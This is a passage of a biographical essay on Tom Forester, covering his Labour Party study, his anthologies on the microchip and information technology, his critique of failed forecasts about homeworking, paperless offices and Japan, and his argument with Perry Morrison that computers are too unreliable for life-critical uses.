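# Tom Forester: writer on the information technology revolution and critic of unreliable computers

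## From British journalism to Griffith University

Tom Forester was a British journalist who became a university lecturer in Australia and wrote about the effects of cheap computers on work, home life and politics. Between 1980 and 1993 he published seven books on new technology. Two of them, the anthologies *The Microelectronics Revolution* (1980) and *The Information Technology Revolution* (1985), collected arguments from the debate over the microchip as it happened. He later criticised the forecasts that came out of that debate. He thought the "information society", in which handling information would overtake making goods as the main economic activity, had failed to arrive. He is also linked to the younger field of computer ethics through Perry Morrison, with whom he wrote the textbook *Computer Ethics* and argued that digital computers are inherently unreliable. His scepticism is of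 interest partly because he had earlier done much to publicise the information technology revolution.

The facts of Forester's life come mostly from publishers' short author notes. According to one, on the bookseller Wob's page *Books by Tom Forester*, he went to Sussex University and Balliol College, Oxford, and studied and worked in America and the Pacific Rim. The note gives no dates or subjects.

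### The Labour book of 1976

In 1976 the London publisher Heinemann brought out *The Labour Party and the Working Class*, a 166-page book by a Tom Forester. He was very probably the same man who later wrote about computers. EconBiz, a German library service for economics, lists the American edition and the computer books under one author's name, but catalogues often merge namesakes. His journalism is better evidence. In 1985 MIT Press introduced the editor of *The Information Technology Revolution* as a freelance journalist living in England, with articles in *New Society*, *The Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Sunday Times*, *New Statesman* and *Labour Weekly*, the Labour Party's own newspaper. A Tom Forester also contributed to *What Went Wrong*, a volume of left-wing essays on Labour's defeat in the 1979 election. A Conservative briefing on the book lists him alongside the Labour MPs Frank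 Field and Michael Meacher and two former advisers to Tony Benn.

The publishers' notes omit the Labour book. They credit him with five books in 1989 and seven by the end of 1993, and the technology titles alone account for both totals. But a publisher promoting a computer book had little reason to mention a study of Labour voters.

*New Society*, a weekly magazine on social affairs, comes first in the 1985 list. The list shows that Forester wrote for the magazine, but not that he was on its staff in the late 1970s.

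Forester begins his 1976 book by asking why more than half of Britain's manual workers repeatedly voted Labour when the party made little effort to win them. Local parties were small, did little between elections and kept their members largely through social events. Forester concluded that Labour "has always had an essentially passive relationship to the working class". Those voters were loyal partly because of the party's historical tie to the trade unions.

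He then argued from the party's early history that Labour had not begun as a socialist party and lost its principles in office, as many on the left believed. In his account, Keir Hardie and the other founders wanted a party with union backing because socialist propaganda had failed to win people over in the 1880s and 1890s, and they set out to attract voters who were not socialists. He explained even Clause IV, the passage on common ownership that Labour adopted in 1918, as a way to look different from the other large parties. If he was right, Labour had no radical past to betray, and its MPs who behaved like Conservatives were acting on the only mandate they had.

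Robert Barltrop reviewed the book for the Socialist Party of Great Britain, a small Marxist party that has always opposed Labour. His *Gluttons For Punishment* praised the book's history but criticised its sociology. Forester had counted foremen as working class and clerks as middle class, which is plainly wrong to a Marxist because both live by selling their labour. Barltrop also complained that Forester never explained why, given what he had written, he was in the Labour Party himself. Barltrop's praise deserves somewhat less weight because his party had long held that Labour was never socialist and was glad to hear a Labour member agree. An academic review followed in *International Labor and Working-Class History* (1977).

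If the same Forester wrote the book, he checked the record to test a story that everyone in his circle repeated, and fifteen years later he did the same with the futurologists' claims.

### The microchip and the fear for jobs

Forester came to his subject through a British panic about the microprocessor, which puts the working core of a computer on one silicon chip. By 1978 such chips cost a few pounds. On 31 March that year, BBC 2 broadcast Goldwyn's documentary *Now the Chips are Down* (1978) in its *Horizon* series. It showed a driverless tractor, a warehouse that needed no staff, and a machine that read aloud to a blind man. In its billing, the BBC predicted that automation would eliminate "millions of jobs" and asked why nobody was talking about it. A studio debate followed, with guests from industry, a trade union and the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex.

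Forecasts of job losses soon became a major topic of discussion. Chris Harman, a revolutionary socialist, collected many of them in his 1979 pamphlet *Is a Machine After Your Job?* In May 1978 the research department of ASTMS, a white-collar union, predicted five million unemployed in Britain by the mid-1990s, even if the government did everything it could to expand the economy. In September a spokesman for the television programme *TV Eye* called three to four million "a definite possibility". In November the press obtained an unpublished report to the government by Ray Curnow and Iann Barron, who, as Harman quoted them, expected 10 to 15 per cent of the workforce to be unemployed, roughly the level of the 1930s slump. The concern also reached Canada. Officials in Ottawa reviewed *The Collapse of Work*, a spring 1979 book by Clive Jenkins and Barry Sherman that also forecast five million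 unemployed, and the report of the Government of Canada (1979) opens with the question of whether Canada would have 2.5 million unemployed by 1990.

These forecasts came from a handful of connected people, though a newspaper reader in 1978 could easily have taken them for a consensus. Jenkins led ASTMS and Sherman was its director of research, so both predictions of five million came from one union office. Sherman had also sat on the *Horizon* panel. Curnow worked at the same Sussex unit as another panellist, and Barron was a founder of INMOS, a chip company in which the state had just invested £50 million.

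The quarrel was mainly about jobs in the service sector. Nobody expected chip factories to employ many people. INMOS planned on 4,000 jobs in Britain, and the *Horizon* programme estimated that a fully computerised country would need 60,000 software engineers. Optimists expected offices, shops and public services to take in workers who lost factory jobs, as they had when the first computers arrived. Carolyn Hayman, a government economist, said that services could go on absorbing them. Pessimists replied that this time the machines were aimed at services themselves. Harman reckoned that a word processor could replace two typists out of three, and the economist George Ray thought employment in services might fall by 1¼ million in twelve years. Past experience could not settle the matter, because the pessimists were arguing that services would no longer absorb displaced workers as they had before.

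James Callaghan's Labour government was quick to fund microelectronics but cautious about forecasts of job losses. In June 1978 the Prime Minister asked the Central Policy Review Staff, the government's internal think tank, to study the social effects, and it reported on 6 December, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament. The think tank thought the gloomier estimates had left out the new markets that microelectronics would create. Five days later an employment minister, John Golding, refused to give any figure for jobs lost or gained. He argued, in Hansard, that if Britain fell behind its competitors it would face mass unemployment anyway, without the new wealth to deal with it. By then ministers had committed more than £400 million to the technology, according to a newspaper count that Harman repeated. *New Society* had reported in November that the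 Department of Employment had three people looking into the loss of jobs.

On the right, a Conservative pamphlet of May 1979, reprinted in Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips*, dismissed the threat to jobs as a "non-problem". Yet its author expected between three and five million workers to need entirely new skills within a decade, and thought that obstacles such as council housing and pensions that did not transfer kept them where they were. The author wanted to make it easier for workers to move, whereas Harman wanted them to seize control of the machines. Both assumed that enormous change would come soon.

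Forester recalled all this with some relish in a November 1991 address in Zurich, published as *Megatrends or Megamistakes?* (1992). He reminded his audience of a report in which the German firm Siemens had supposedly written off 40 per cent of office jobs, and of a Dutch party's plan to tax automation.

### The anthologies

Blackwell published *The Microelectronics Revolution*, a paperback of about 600 pages, on 28 August 1980, and MIT Press followed with an American edition in 1981. Forester selected and arranged the articles, which were by other writers, and wrote the introduction. According to the publisher's description, the book starts with the origins and nature of microelectronics, the chip industry and chips in everyday products. It then covers the factory, the office, employment and industrial relations, and ends with the information society. Each chapter closes with a guide to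 further reading. Blackwell intended the book for courses for managers, trade unionists and college students.

He was one of many writers covering the chip. Britain's official awareness campaign, together with heavy media coverage and a stream of books, had made it familiar to a wide public within about two years, according to a study by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development.

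*The Information Technology Revolution*, the 1985 sequel, contains nothing from the first book. Its 48 papers all date from between June 1980 and June 1984 and are arranged in four parts: "The Computer Revolution", "The Human Interface", "The Impact on Work" and "Implications for Society". Most chapters open with a general article, followed by case studies or a closer look at one issue. Many of the writers were engineers. Others came from business magazines, and four of the papers are from *Business Week*.

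Forester's view of the information technology revolution shows best in how he arranged the 1985 volume, where he set sceptical pieces beside enthusiastic ones. An article by Jack Nilles, an American advocate of working from home by computer, comes directly before William Renfro's "Second thoughts on moving the office home". Vincent Giuliano's article on the mechanisation of office work is followed by "The automated office: myth versus reality". On jobs, Forester began with "Automation is good for us" by Patrick Jenkin, a Conservative politician who had been Margaret Thatcher's industry secretary, and followed it with "Job losses now, maybe some later" and "High tech is low on jobs". The chapter on artificial intelligence has Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on Japan's plan for a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers, then "The myths of artificial intelligence" by Joseph Weizenbaum,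 the MIT computer scientist who had become the field's best-known critic from within. Margaret Boden, a philosopher at Sussex, then discusses the social impact of thinking machines.

As editor, Forester arranged the book's contents as well as collecting them. In 1985 it already included other writers' doubts about homeworking, the paperless office and intelligent machines. Forester later voiced these doubts himself, but he had not yet adopted them. The book has "revolution" in its title, and MIT Press advertised it with a comparison it credited to him: if cars had developed as computers had, a Rolls-Royce would cost $2.75 and run three million miles on a gallon.

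L. Johnson, reviewing the book in the *Journal of Information Technology* (1986), called it "a complete guide to information technology" and recommended it to everyone from executives to social scientists. The review is a few short paragraphs and mostly lists the contents, so it is some evidence that people liked the format, but weaker evidence that anyone had tested the arguments.

*The Materials Revolution* (1988) follows the two earlier collections in title and method. Forester again gathered articles from the general press and specialist journals and added a long introduction. But the subject is new materials, among them superconductors, high-performance plastics and optical fibres, and the book covers computers only briefly, for instance in a chapter on successors to silicon. In the introduction he warned that Japan's commitment to such materials could leave the West behind, a rivalry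 he returned to in *Silicon Samurai* (1993).

### Brisbane

Forester emigrated to Australia between April 1985 and 1988, but no source gives the exact year. In April 1985 MIT Press still described him as living in England. In 1988 the note to *The Materials Revolution* listed him as a lecturer in the Division of Science and Technology at Griffith University in Brisbane.

Before that, Forester had probably worked from home for years. In his Zurich address he mentioned doing so full-time for seven years while bringing up a young family. He did not date those years, but they fit a freelance career in England much better than a university post, and he had also followed five other homeworkers in Britain. Few people then writing about the "electronic cottage", the home as a place of computer-based work, could claim as much experience of working in one.

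Forester rose at an ordinary pace at Griffith. The publisher's text for *Computers in the Human Context*, his 1989 anthology, describes him as a lecturer and Director of the Foundation Programme in the university's school of computing. By December 1992 he was a senior lecturer. Mark Snyder, an American doctoral student, called him an "information-studies professor" in a 1990 review of *High-Tech Society*, Forester's 1987 survey of the field, but Griffith never seems to have given him that title.

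In Australia Forester also found his collaborator, Perry Morrison, who taught at the University of New England in Armidale, New South Wales. Morrison later lectured in psychology at the National University of Singapore, the post given in the second edition of their book *Computer Ethics*. A psychologist was a useful partner for a journalist with a background in politics, because much of their writing on computer failure concerns the people who build, trust and misuse the machines.

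The last public traces of Forester are that second edition, which MIT Press published in December 1993, and an ABC television interview with the science broadcaster Robyn Williams. The interview aired on 3 January of either 1993 or 1994; the surviving citation gives both years. No later book, job or obituary has come to light.

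## The information society that did not arrive

In about four years, Forester went from explaining the information technology revolution to the public to arguing that it had changed very little. MIT Press advertised *High-Tech Society*, published in June 1987, as the story of a revolution "transforming society". Forester was more guarded, and Snyder found the book balanced. America had created 20 million service jobs in ten years, and Forester doubted that it could keep up that rate. He also quoted an MIT computer scientist who thought computer literacy "pure baloney". But he titled one chapter "Factories of the future", with no question mark, whereas in 1991 he joked that the factory of the future was still where it had always been, in the future.

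Forester's doubts were public by 1989, when his anthology *Computers in the Human Context* collected studies of what companies had gained from computers and communications equipment. Companies were spending over $300 billion a year on this equipment. According to the publisher's summary, they were wasting much of that money, and the economic payoff had been slow. Several contributors attacked the electronic cottage, "teledemocracy" (voting and debating by computer) and the idea of a post-industrial society. Timing helps to explain the change. Few offices had desktop computers in 1980, so writers had to guess at their effects until researchers had several years of use to study, by the late 1980s.

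Forester made his full argument in the Zurich address, which opened an international conference on the information society on 18 November 1991. *Computers and Society*, a bulletin for computing professionals, printed the address in October 1992, according to the bibliography dblp. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sent it to its readers that December. Forester said computers were "useful tools - no more, no less". He argued that forecasters had gone wrong by thinking too much about what machines could do and too little about what people needed and could manage. Computers had also brought problems that few had forecast, from failing software to hacking. He said that forecasters seldom publicise their own mistakes, but did not mention his own *High-Tech Society* or his two anthologies on the "revolution".

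### Factories and offices

Analysts had confidently expected the United States to have more than 250,000 industrial robots by 1990. Forester reported that there were only 37,000, and that some had already gone to training centres and scrap dealers. World sales had peaked in 1987 because users found robots more expensive to look after than people. Simpler automation was also scarce. Only 11 per cent of the machine tools in American metalworking were computer-controlled, and 53 per cent of the plants in one survey had no automated machines.

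The number of robots in American factories passed 250,000 in the second half of the 2010s, about a quarter of a century later than predicted. By the mid-2020s, more than four million were in use worldwide, but factories without workers are still rare. Forester had noticed manufacturers giving up on total automation and settling for steady upgrading, and that is broadly what they did over the following thirty years.

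He called the "paperless" office one of the funniest predictions. Americans had used about 4 trillion pages in the previous year, up from 2.5 trillion in 1986, and the most successful office machines of the time, the photocopier and the fax, both used paper. His long-run comparison is weaker, because he said that American paper consumption had risen by 320 per cent in 30 years and the economy by 280 per cent, which is only about a tenth more paper for each dollar of output. He was right for another decade. American use of printing and writing paper peaked around 2000 and has fallen steeply since, as people moved to reading on screens and to e-mail, which he had thought slow to catch on. He allowed that the electronic exchange of documents might reduce paper use one day.

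Forester recalled a US Senate committee report that had discussed a 22-hour working week by 1985 and retirement at 38. According to one survey, however, the average American working week, including travel, grew from under 41 hours in 1973 to nearly 47 in 1989, while leisure time fell by 37 per cent. The fall in leisure is hard to believe, because time-diary studies, in which people write down what they do through the day, found no such collapse. But Forester's argument required only that the leisure society had not arrived, and it still hasn't, since full-time workers in America work about 40 hours a week.

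He said computers had not put millions out of work either, mainly because companies were introducing them more slowly and messily than expected. But he thought investment in computers might still reduce the number of jobs, and many manufacturers planned to hire fewer people in the next recovery.

Forester's boldest claim was about productivity, where he found it "hard to detect any pay-off at all". He mentioned the usual explanation for the delay, that managers needed time to learn how to use the equipment, then moved on to a survey in which 66 per cent of American executives admitted to playing games on their computers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson reviewed the same research at about that time in *The Productivity of Information Technology*. He agreed that most studies had found no significant gain, but judged the evidence inconclusive and thought it premature to call computers a bad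 investment. A later version, *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, attributes the shortfall as much to poor measurement as to mismanagement. Brynjolfsson's caution proved sounder than Forester's claim, as American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade, and economists give information technology much of the credit.

### The electronic cottage

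Nilles proposed "telecommuting" in the early 1970s, just after the oil crisis had shaken the American economy, and the writer Alvin Toffler popularised electronic homeworking in *The Third Wave* (1980). In 1971, AT&T already expected all Americans to work from home by 1990. Although this did not happen, the idea remained attractive. The Gulbenkian Foundation (1995), which recounted some of this history, asked why people who worked with information should stay in cities when a cottage in Cumbria would do as well.

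Forester attacked the idea in the journal *Futures* in 1988. In a passage quoted by the magazine *Current*, he wrote that its promoters had "consistently underestimated the psychological problems of working at home", which included noise and friction with the family. In Zurich he added loneliness, overwork, burnout and the difficulty of separating work from leisure, and said he had experienced most of these in his own seven years of working at home. Of the five other homeworkers he had followed, only one kept it up in the long run. He also objected that most homes were short of space, few occupations suited homeworking, and employers had trouble managing people remotely. Surveys put full-time homeworkers at about 10 per cent of the American and European workforce, much as before, and only a very small number of people used computers to work at home instead of commuting.

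A sample of six homeworkers, including the author, can show what goes wrong but not how many people would accept those problems to avoid commuting. Forester also judged telecommuting by whether people did it full time. He had noticed professionals taking more work home in an "electronic briefcase", but he treated this as a side issue, although it turned out to be the start of the trend. According to *Telecommunications and the Location of Work*, a 1994 survey by LINK Resources counted almost nine million Americans who telecommuted, typically for one or two days a week, and most office workers liked the idea of doing so on at least some days. Forester had told his audience to distrust sources like LINK, a market research firm, but even half its count would be hard to reconcile with the expert opinion he quoted in 1991 that telecommuting was "not a significant phenomenon".

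The pandemic of 2020 made employers try homeworking all at once. In the mid-2020s Americans work roughly a quarter of their paid days at home, and many of them go to a workplace on the other days. Forester's practical objections to homeworking quickly stopped applying to work that could be done by computer. His psychological objections have held up better, and the popularity of the mixed week suggests that many people miss company and a separation between work and home. Almost nobody had been able to try such a week with good equipment when he wrote, so he could not have learned from the surveys of the 1980s how many people wanted one.

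### Shopping and banking by screen

The evidence against home shopping and home banking looked overwhelming in 1991. Viewtron, a Florida service owned by the newspaper group Knight-Ridder, had offered news, shopping and banking by videotex, which sent pages of text to a screen at home. It signed up 5,000 customers and had lost $50 million, about $10,000 per customer, by the time it closed in 1986. Forecasters in 1980 had predicted that 5 per cent of American households would have videotex by 1985, but Forester found that fewer than 1 per cent did. Chemical Bank of New York had closed its home-banking service, Pronto, in 1988 with a reported 21,000 subscribers. The largest home-banking service in the world, in Hamburg, claimed 50,000.

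Forester gave two kinds of reason for these failures without separating them. Some were faults in the product: confusing on-screen instructions, awkward payment and delivery, a poor choice of goods, slow service and high charges. Others concerned the customers. He said that people enjoyed going out to the shops and meeting friends there, and that "customers aren't demanding" home banking. A better product can fix the faults but can't change people's liking for shops, so it matters which reason caused the failures. Viewtron's failure does not show which, because the service its customers turned down was both clumsy and expensive.

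France offered a better test because its telephone authority gave households free terminals for Minitel, the national videotex system, which removed part of the cost that Forester blamed elsewhere. Minitel became the only videotex system in the world with a mass audience. Forester put the number of terminals at about 2.5 million, then remarked that the novelty of exchanging sexy messages was wearing off. He could have concluded that many households would use such services once someone else paid for the terminals.

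By the mid-2020s about a sixth of American retail spending had moved online, and most Americans did their banking by phone or computer. Forester was wrong about banking. He had objected that a home terminal could not handle cash and that most people did too little banking to justify the cost, but the internet brought the cost down to almost nothing and cards reduced the need for cash. He was partly right about shopping, since most retail spending still goes to physical shops, though people may go there as much because the shops are nearby as for the social contact.

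Forester's argument about the "cashless" society relied on a poor measure, the number of banknotes in circulation. He pointed out that it was not falling, and that in Australia it was growing in line with the economy. However, people also hoard notes. Australians now hold far more of them than in 1991 but pay cash for only a small share of what they buy.

His doubts about teledemocracy were better founded. A review of 13 American experiments had found only a marginal effect on political participation, because people already had more messages than they could absorb. American turnout has since recovered, reaching its highest level in over a century in 2020, but push-button voting did not cause the rise.

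The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early statements about the future of networks, lists Forester's remark that home life "remains basically the same" as a prediction. He was describing the evidence of 1991, and his description was fair. But he also explained that evidence by lasting facts about people, such as their pleasure in shopping, and a reader could reasonably apply that explanation to the future too. A 1997 textbook, *Computers, Ethics, and Society*, reprinted the passage two years after Amazon began selling books over the web.

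### Why forecasts fail

Forester drew on two American writers for his diagnosis. Steven Schnaars, whose book *Megamistakes* (1989) supplied half the title of the address, had reviewed the technology forecasts of the 1960s, which included plastic houses, farms on the ocean floor and holidays on the moon. The best set of forecasts had a success rate of about 15 per cent. Schnaars blamed the forecasters' sense of wonder, which led them to overrate both the machines and the public's desire for them. The journalist Herb Brody had checked market research firms' forecasts for robots, videotex, CD-ROMs and other products. He found that the firms had exaggerated nearly every market, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, mainly because most of their information came from inventors and vendors. They also extended existing trends in a straight line, overlooked developments in related fields and underestimated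 how long older products would remain competitive.

Brody also found that forecasters greatly underestimated how long new things take to spread. Forester reported this finding but did not apply it to his own examples. If new products usually spread slowly, poor sales after ten years are weak evidence that people do not want them. CD-ROMs, one of the products in Brody's survey, were standard in home computers by the mid-1990s.

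Rob Kling, an American scholar of computing who had contributed to *Computers in the Human Context*, came close to this objection. In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, Kling (1994) sorted writing about computers into genres such as utopian, anti-utopian and realist, and listed the published address among works that mix genres and can inherit their faults. He did not say which faults he meant, but his criticism of realist writers fits Forester well. He found that their close attention to machines in use tied them to the present, so they handled long-term possibilities badly. Less than three years after Zurich, Kling could already point to CompuServe, Prodigy and tens of thousands of bulletin boards that individuals ran on their own computers.

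In the anti-utopian second half of the address, Forester said that computers had dehumanised activities from shopping to hospital care, reduced contact between people at work and speeded up the pace of life. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that life went on much as before. He could reply that the predicted changes had failed to happen and unpredicted ones had come instead, but that would still mean computers had changed society.

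His main example of an unpredicted change was information overload. Scientists had at least 40,000 journals to follow, with more than a million new papers a year, and the average American household had the television on for over seven hours a day. Managers put off decisions by asking for another report. Forester thought people had plenty of technology for storing and sending information but needed technology to help them make sense of it. In some of his least dated remarks from 1991, he also made fun of "e.mail addicts" and of bosses who rang their staff at home, which he thought blurred the line between work and the rest of life.

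Forester got one of his stories wrong, though. He said that an American satellite had recorded the hole in the ozone layer in 1979, that the data lay among 3 million unread tapes, and that British scientists found it there in 1986. The British team actually found the hole with ground instruments in Antarctica and published in 1985. NASA then found it in its own satellite data, where software had flagged the low readings as probable errors. The true story supports his point about interpretation at least as well.

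Forester ended by asking people to decide first what they wanted, such as a decent home, a satisfying family life, a clean environment and an interesting job, and then to direct technology towards these "simple, human ends". The rule is attractive for deciding what to build but less useful for forecasting, because people who had only seen Viewtron could not easily judge whether they would want a good online shop.

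### Japan's conquest of the industry

Eighteen months after Zurich, Forester published a forecast of his own, *Silicon Samurai* (1993). According to the publisher's summary, he argued that Japan was about to overtake America as the leading power in information technology, and that by far the greater part of the industry would pass into Japanese hands if America and Europe carried on with business as usual. He covered consumer electronics, chips, computers, software and telecommunications in turn. His examples included the transistor, the colour television, the microwave oven and the industrial robot, all American inventions that Japanese firms now made. One consultant praised the book for showing "certain doom for the American IT industry", although Forester's forecast was conditional.

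The worry was common. American experts at a conference that the National Academies recorded in 1992 saw growing evidence that their country lagged behind Japan in turning civilian technology into products. The next year, the economist Gary Saxonhouse wrote in *What's All This About Japanese Technology Policy?* that Japan's apparent success troubled the leaders of other rich countries, but that even Japanese policymakers seemed not to understand how Japan had achieved it.

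American firms regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993, the year the book came out, and Japan's share has since fallen from about half to about a tenth. Anchordoguy (2005), in *Reprogramming Japan*, blamed the Japanese crisis on an economic system that relied on state support for chosen large firms and on permanent employment. Takashi Yunogami, in a chapter of *Recovering from Success*, argued that Japanese chip makers had built in more quality than they needed. Yet a reviewer in *American Scientist* welcomed the historian Alfred Chandler's reminder, in his book on the electronics industry, that Japan's big firms were still strong after a decade of economic trouble at home.

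Forester's "if" partly excuses him, because people may act on a warning and so prevent what it describes. Washington had already given up business as usual in chips, with a trade agreement in 1986 and a research consortium, Sematech, in 1987. But his condition covered only what America and Europe might do. It left out trouble inside Japan, where share prices had been falling since 1990, and the industry's shift towards microprocessors and software, in which American companies led. He had extended a trend and overlooked developments in a related field, two of the mistakes that Brody had found in the market researchers. His mistakes were less serious than theirs, since Japan did lead in consumer electronics and he had no product to sell. He had also come closer six years earlier in *High-Tech Society*, where, as Snyder reported, he doubted that America's decline was imminent, because Japan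 and Europe had serious internal problems.

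## The argument that computers are inherently unreliable

In June 1990 Forester and Morrison made a more radical argument than any in the Zurich address. Their *Futures* article, "Computer Unreliability and Social Vulnerability", concludes that nobody should use computers in life-critical applications, where a failure can kill, such as flight control and radiation therapy. A Brazilian management journal printed a translation, *A insegurança do computador e a vulnerabilidade social*, in December 1991.

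The argument starts from society's growing dependence on computers, which makes their failures more harmful. According to the argument, digital computers are inherently unreliable for two reasons: they tend to fail totally where other machines fail partially, and they are too complex to test thoroughly before use. Institutions and computer scientists have offered remedies, but none is adequate yet, so the conclusion is that people should not trust computers with lives.

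Forester and Morrison presented the two reasons as a departure from earlier writers, though both draw partly on works in their bibliography. David Parnas, a software engineer, had resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. He contrasted analog devices, in which a small change of input produces a small change of output, with discrete-state machines, which move between separate states such as 0 and 1. An engineer who tests an analog device at two settings can usually assume that it will work at the settings in between, whereas a program that works for 99 and 101 may fail at 100. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people should expect accidents in any system whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and too fast for anyone to step in. Morrison had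 written a paper in 1984 on how computers might start a nuclear war by accident.

Perrow was writing about plants such as nuclear reactors, and Parnas about one program of perhaps ten million lines that nobody could try out before a real attack. Forester and Morrison extended these concerns to digital computers in general, and most of the problems with their argument come from that generalization.

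### Dependence and cost

Few people would dispute that society depends on computers. In Zurich, Forester illustrated this dependence with the story of a squirrel that caused a short circuit in Connecticut in 1987 and stopped Nasdaq's share-quotation service for 82 minutes. The same year, a saboteur cut 24 cables in a Sydney tunnel and knocked out 35,000 telephone, fax and sales lines, and a strike by 600 computer staff paralysed the Danish government for four months. These stories have little bearing on whether digital machines are unreliable, since a squirrel, saboteur or strike could also have stopped a manual telephone exchange.

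His figures on cost have a similar weakness. Bank of America gave up on a $20 million system in 1988 after spending five years and another $60 million trying to make it work. At Allstate Insurance, the price of a new system rose from $8 million to $100 million and its completion date slipped from 1987 to 1993. The American Arbitration Association took on computer disputes worth $200 million in 1988, against $31 million in 1984. These figures are good evidence that large software projects are hard to manage. But a late and expensive program may run well once finished, and a rise in disputes is hard to interpret without knowing how many more systems companies were buying.

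Forester also conceded that human error ultimately caused most malfunctions. He could reply that people will always make mistakes in such complex programs. Even so, his concession moves the blame from the digital machine to the work of designing and running it, which people can do well or badly.

### Total failure

Forester told his Zurich audience that computer systems fail completely, whereas analog or mechanical devices may remain partly usable. The claim has some merit. Shooman (1994), in *A Study of Occurrence Rates of Electromagnetic Interference (EMI) to Aircraft*, a report for NASA, suggested why digital electronics might react more sharply to stray radio signals. A small pulse of noise usually shifts an analog signal only slightly, but in a digital system it can flip a bit, and the harm depends on which one. The number 100, stored in eight bits as 01100100, becomes 101 if the last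 bit flips and 228 if the first one does. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several passengers were hurt. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data, and about 6,000 aircraft needed new software or hardware.

However, that A320 landed safely, and Forester overstated the contrast between computers and mechanical devices. UPI (1988) reported that a missing bolt jammed the controls of a US Army helicopter in March 1985, killing 12 men. Computers often fail only partially, which can be more dangerous than failing completely. In June 1980 a faulty chip made American warning displays show incoming Soviet missiles. Officers compared the displays with reports from radars and satellites, found that they disagreed, and stood the bombers down.

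Engineers guard against total failure through redundancy, installing several computers with separate power supplies so that the others can outvote or replace a broken one. They also design for graceful degradation, so that a damaged system switches to a simpler way of working. The A320 has flight-control computers of two different designs. As they fail, the aircraft falls back on simpler control rules, and as a last resort the pilots can steer mechanically with the rudder and the tailplane trim. Forester and Morrison's premise is about a single computer, but justifying the ban requires a claim about the whole aircraft.

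Graceful degradation also has dangers. In December 2014 a cracked solder joint in the rudder system of an AirAsia A320 set off repeated warnings. To clear the warnings, the crew cut power to two computers, which disconnected the autopilot and removed the protection against stalling. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and all 162 people aboard died.

Redundancy also works much less well for software. Three copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so engineers have tried having separate teams write different versions, which then vote on the result. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), showed how much this depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will fail together in about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² =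 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs, or roughly once in 90 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, evidently because programmers find the same things difficult. Redundancy therefore protects well against broken computers, Forester and Morrison's first reason, but only partly against faulty programs, their second.

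### The Black Hawk crashes

Forester's deadliest example was the Black Hawk, an American troop-carrying helicopter. He said 22 servicemen had died in five crashes between 1982 and 1987 before the problem was traced to the helicopter's "fly-by-wire" system. In such a system, computers and wires replace the mechanical links between the pilot's controls and the parts that steer the aircraft.

The figures match a 1987 report by Knight-Ridder Newspapers, which the Los Angeles Times summarised in *Ordinary Radio Waves Allegedly Can Knock Down Combat Copter*. The report blamed radio transmitters for sending false commands through the helicopter's wiring, and quoted a senior Army aviator who had no doubt about it. The Army replied that intensive tests had failed to link a single death to interference. The cause of the crashes had therefore not been established. The Black Hawks of the 1980s also did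 not have fly-by-wire controls. *Sikorsky Debuts Fly-by-Wire UH-60M* (2008) reports that Sikorsky, the manufacturer, began flight tests of the first fly-by-wire version that year. Siniard's *Fly-by-wire technology now used in Army utility helicopters* (2011) still introduced the technology as a replacement for the conventional manual controls.

The older helicopters did have an electrically controlled stabilator, a movable tail surface that affects whether the nose points up or down. According to Military Periscope, interference near a German broadcasting tower moved the stabilator on at least one Black Hawk and pitched the aircraft down. In 1988 the Army assured UPI that interference could move the surface by only four or five degrees, which a trained crew could easily correct, and that human error caused about 80 per cent of Black Hawk crashes. But the Army had never found the cause of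 one fatal crash in 1986, and in August 1989 it awarded a $46.5 million contract to protect the helicopters against interference. Australian Aviation's *Black Hawk Accidents May Spotlight Stabilator Problem* cited Army reports that the stabilator had failed, for whatever reason, in 70 of 160 incidents.

The Army had a motive to play the problem down, and interference may have contributed to some of the deaths. But even if it did, the fault was poor shielding of the electronics, which the Army could fix. This doesn't support the claim that software is too complex to test.

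### Testing

The argument from testing is much stronger, as a calculation that Forester and Morrison did not make shows. A device with 100 independent on/off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Real programs are even harder to test exhaustively, because their behaviour also depends on what happened earlier and on the exact timing of events.

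Testers can try a sample of cases, as engineers do with loads on a bridge, but a sample can support only a modest claim about reliability. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in 10⁹ hours of flight. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, since a system failing at exactly that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of running that long. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

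Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. They also considered whether engineers could test a program, repair each bug, and predict the final failure rate from the trend. Using data from six experimental programs, they found that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to turn up.

The difficulty varies between systems. The six-figure totals apply to those that take in new data many times a second, such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input a day would take little more than a year if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but thought this unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood,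 in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

The arithmetic shows that software cannot be tested thoroughly, but it does not follow, as Forester and Morrison concluded, that software is unreliable. A program does not wear out, and one without mistakes will work every time, although no amount of testing could establish that it has none. The limits of testing are still serious, because someone who puts a program that cannot be tested thoroughly in charge of an aircraft is taking a risk of unknown size.

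### The Therac-25

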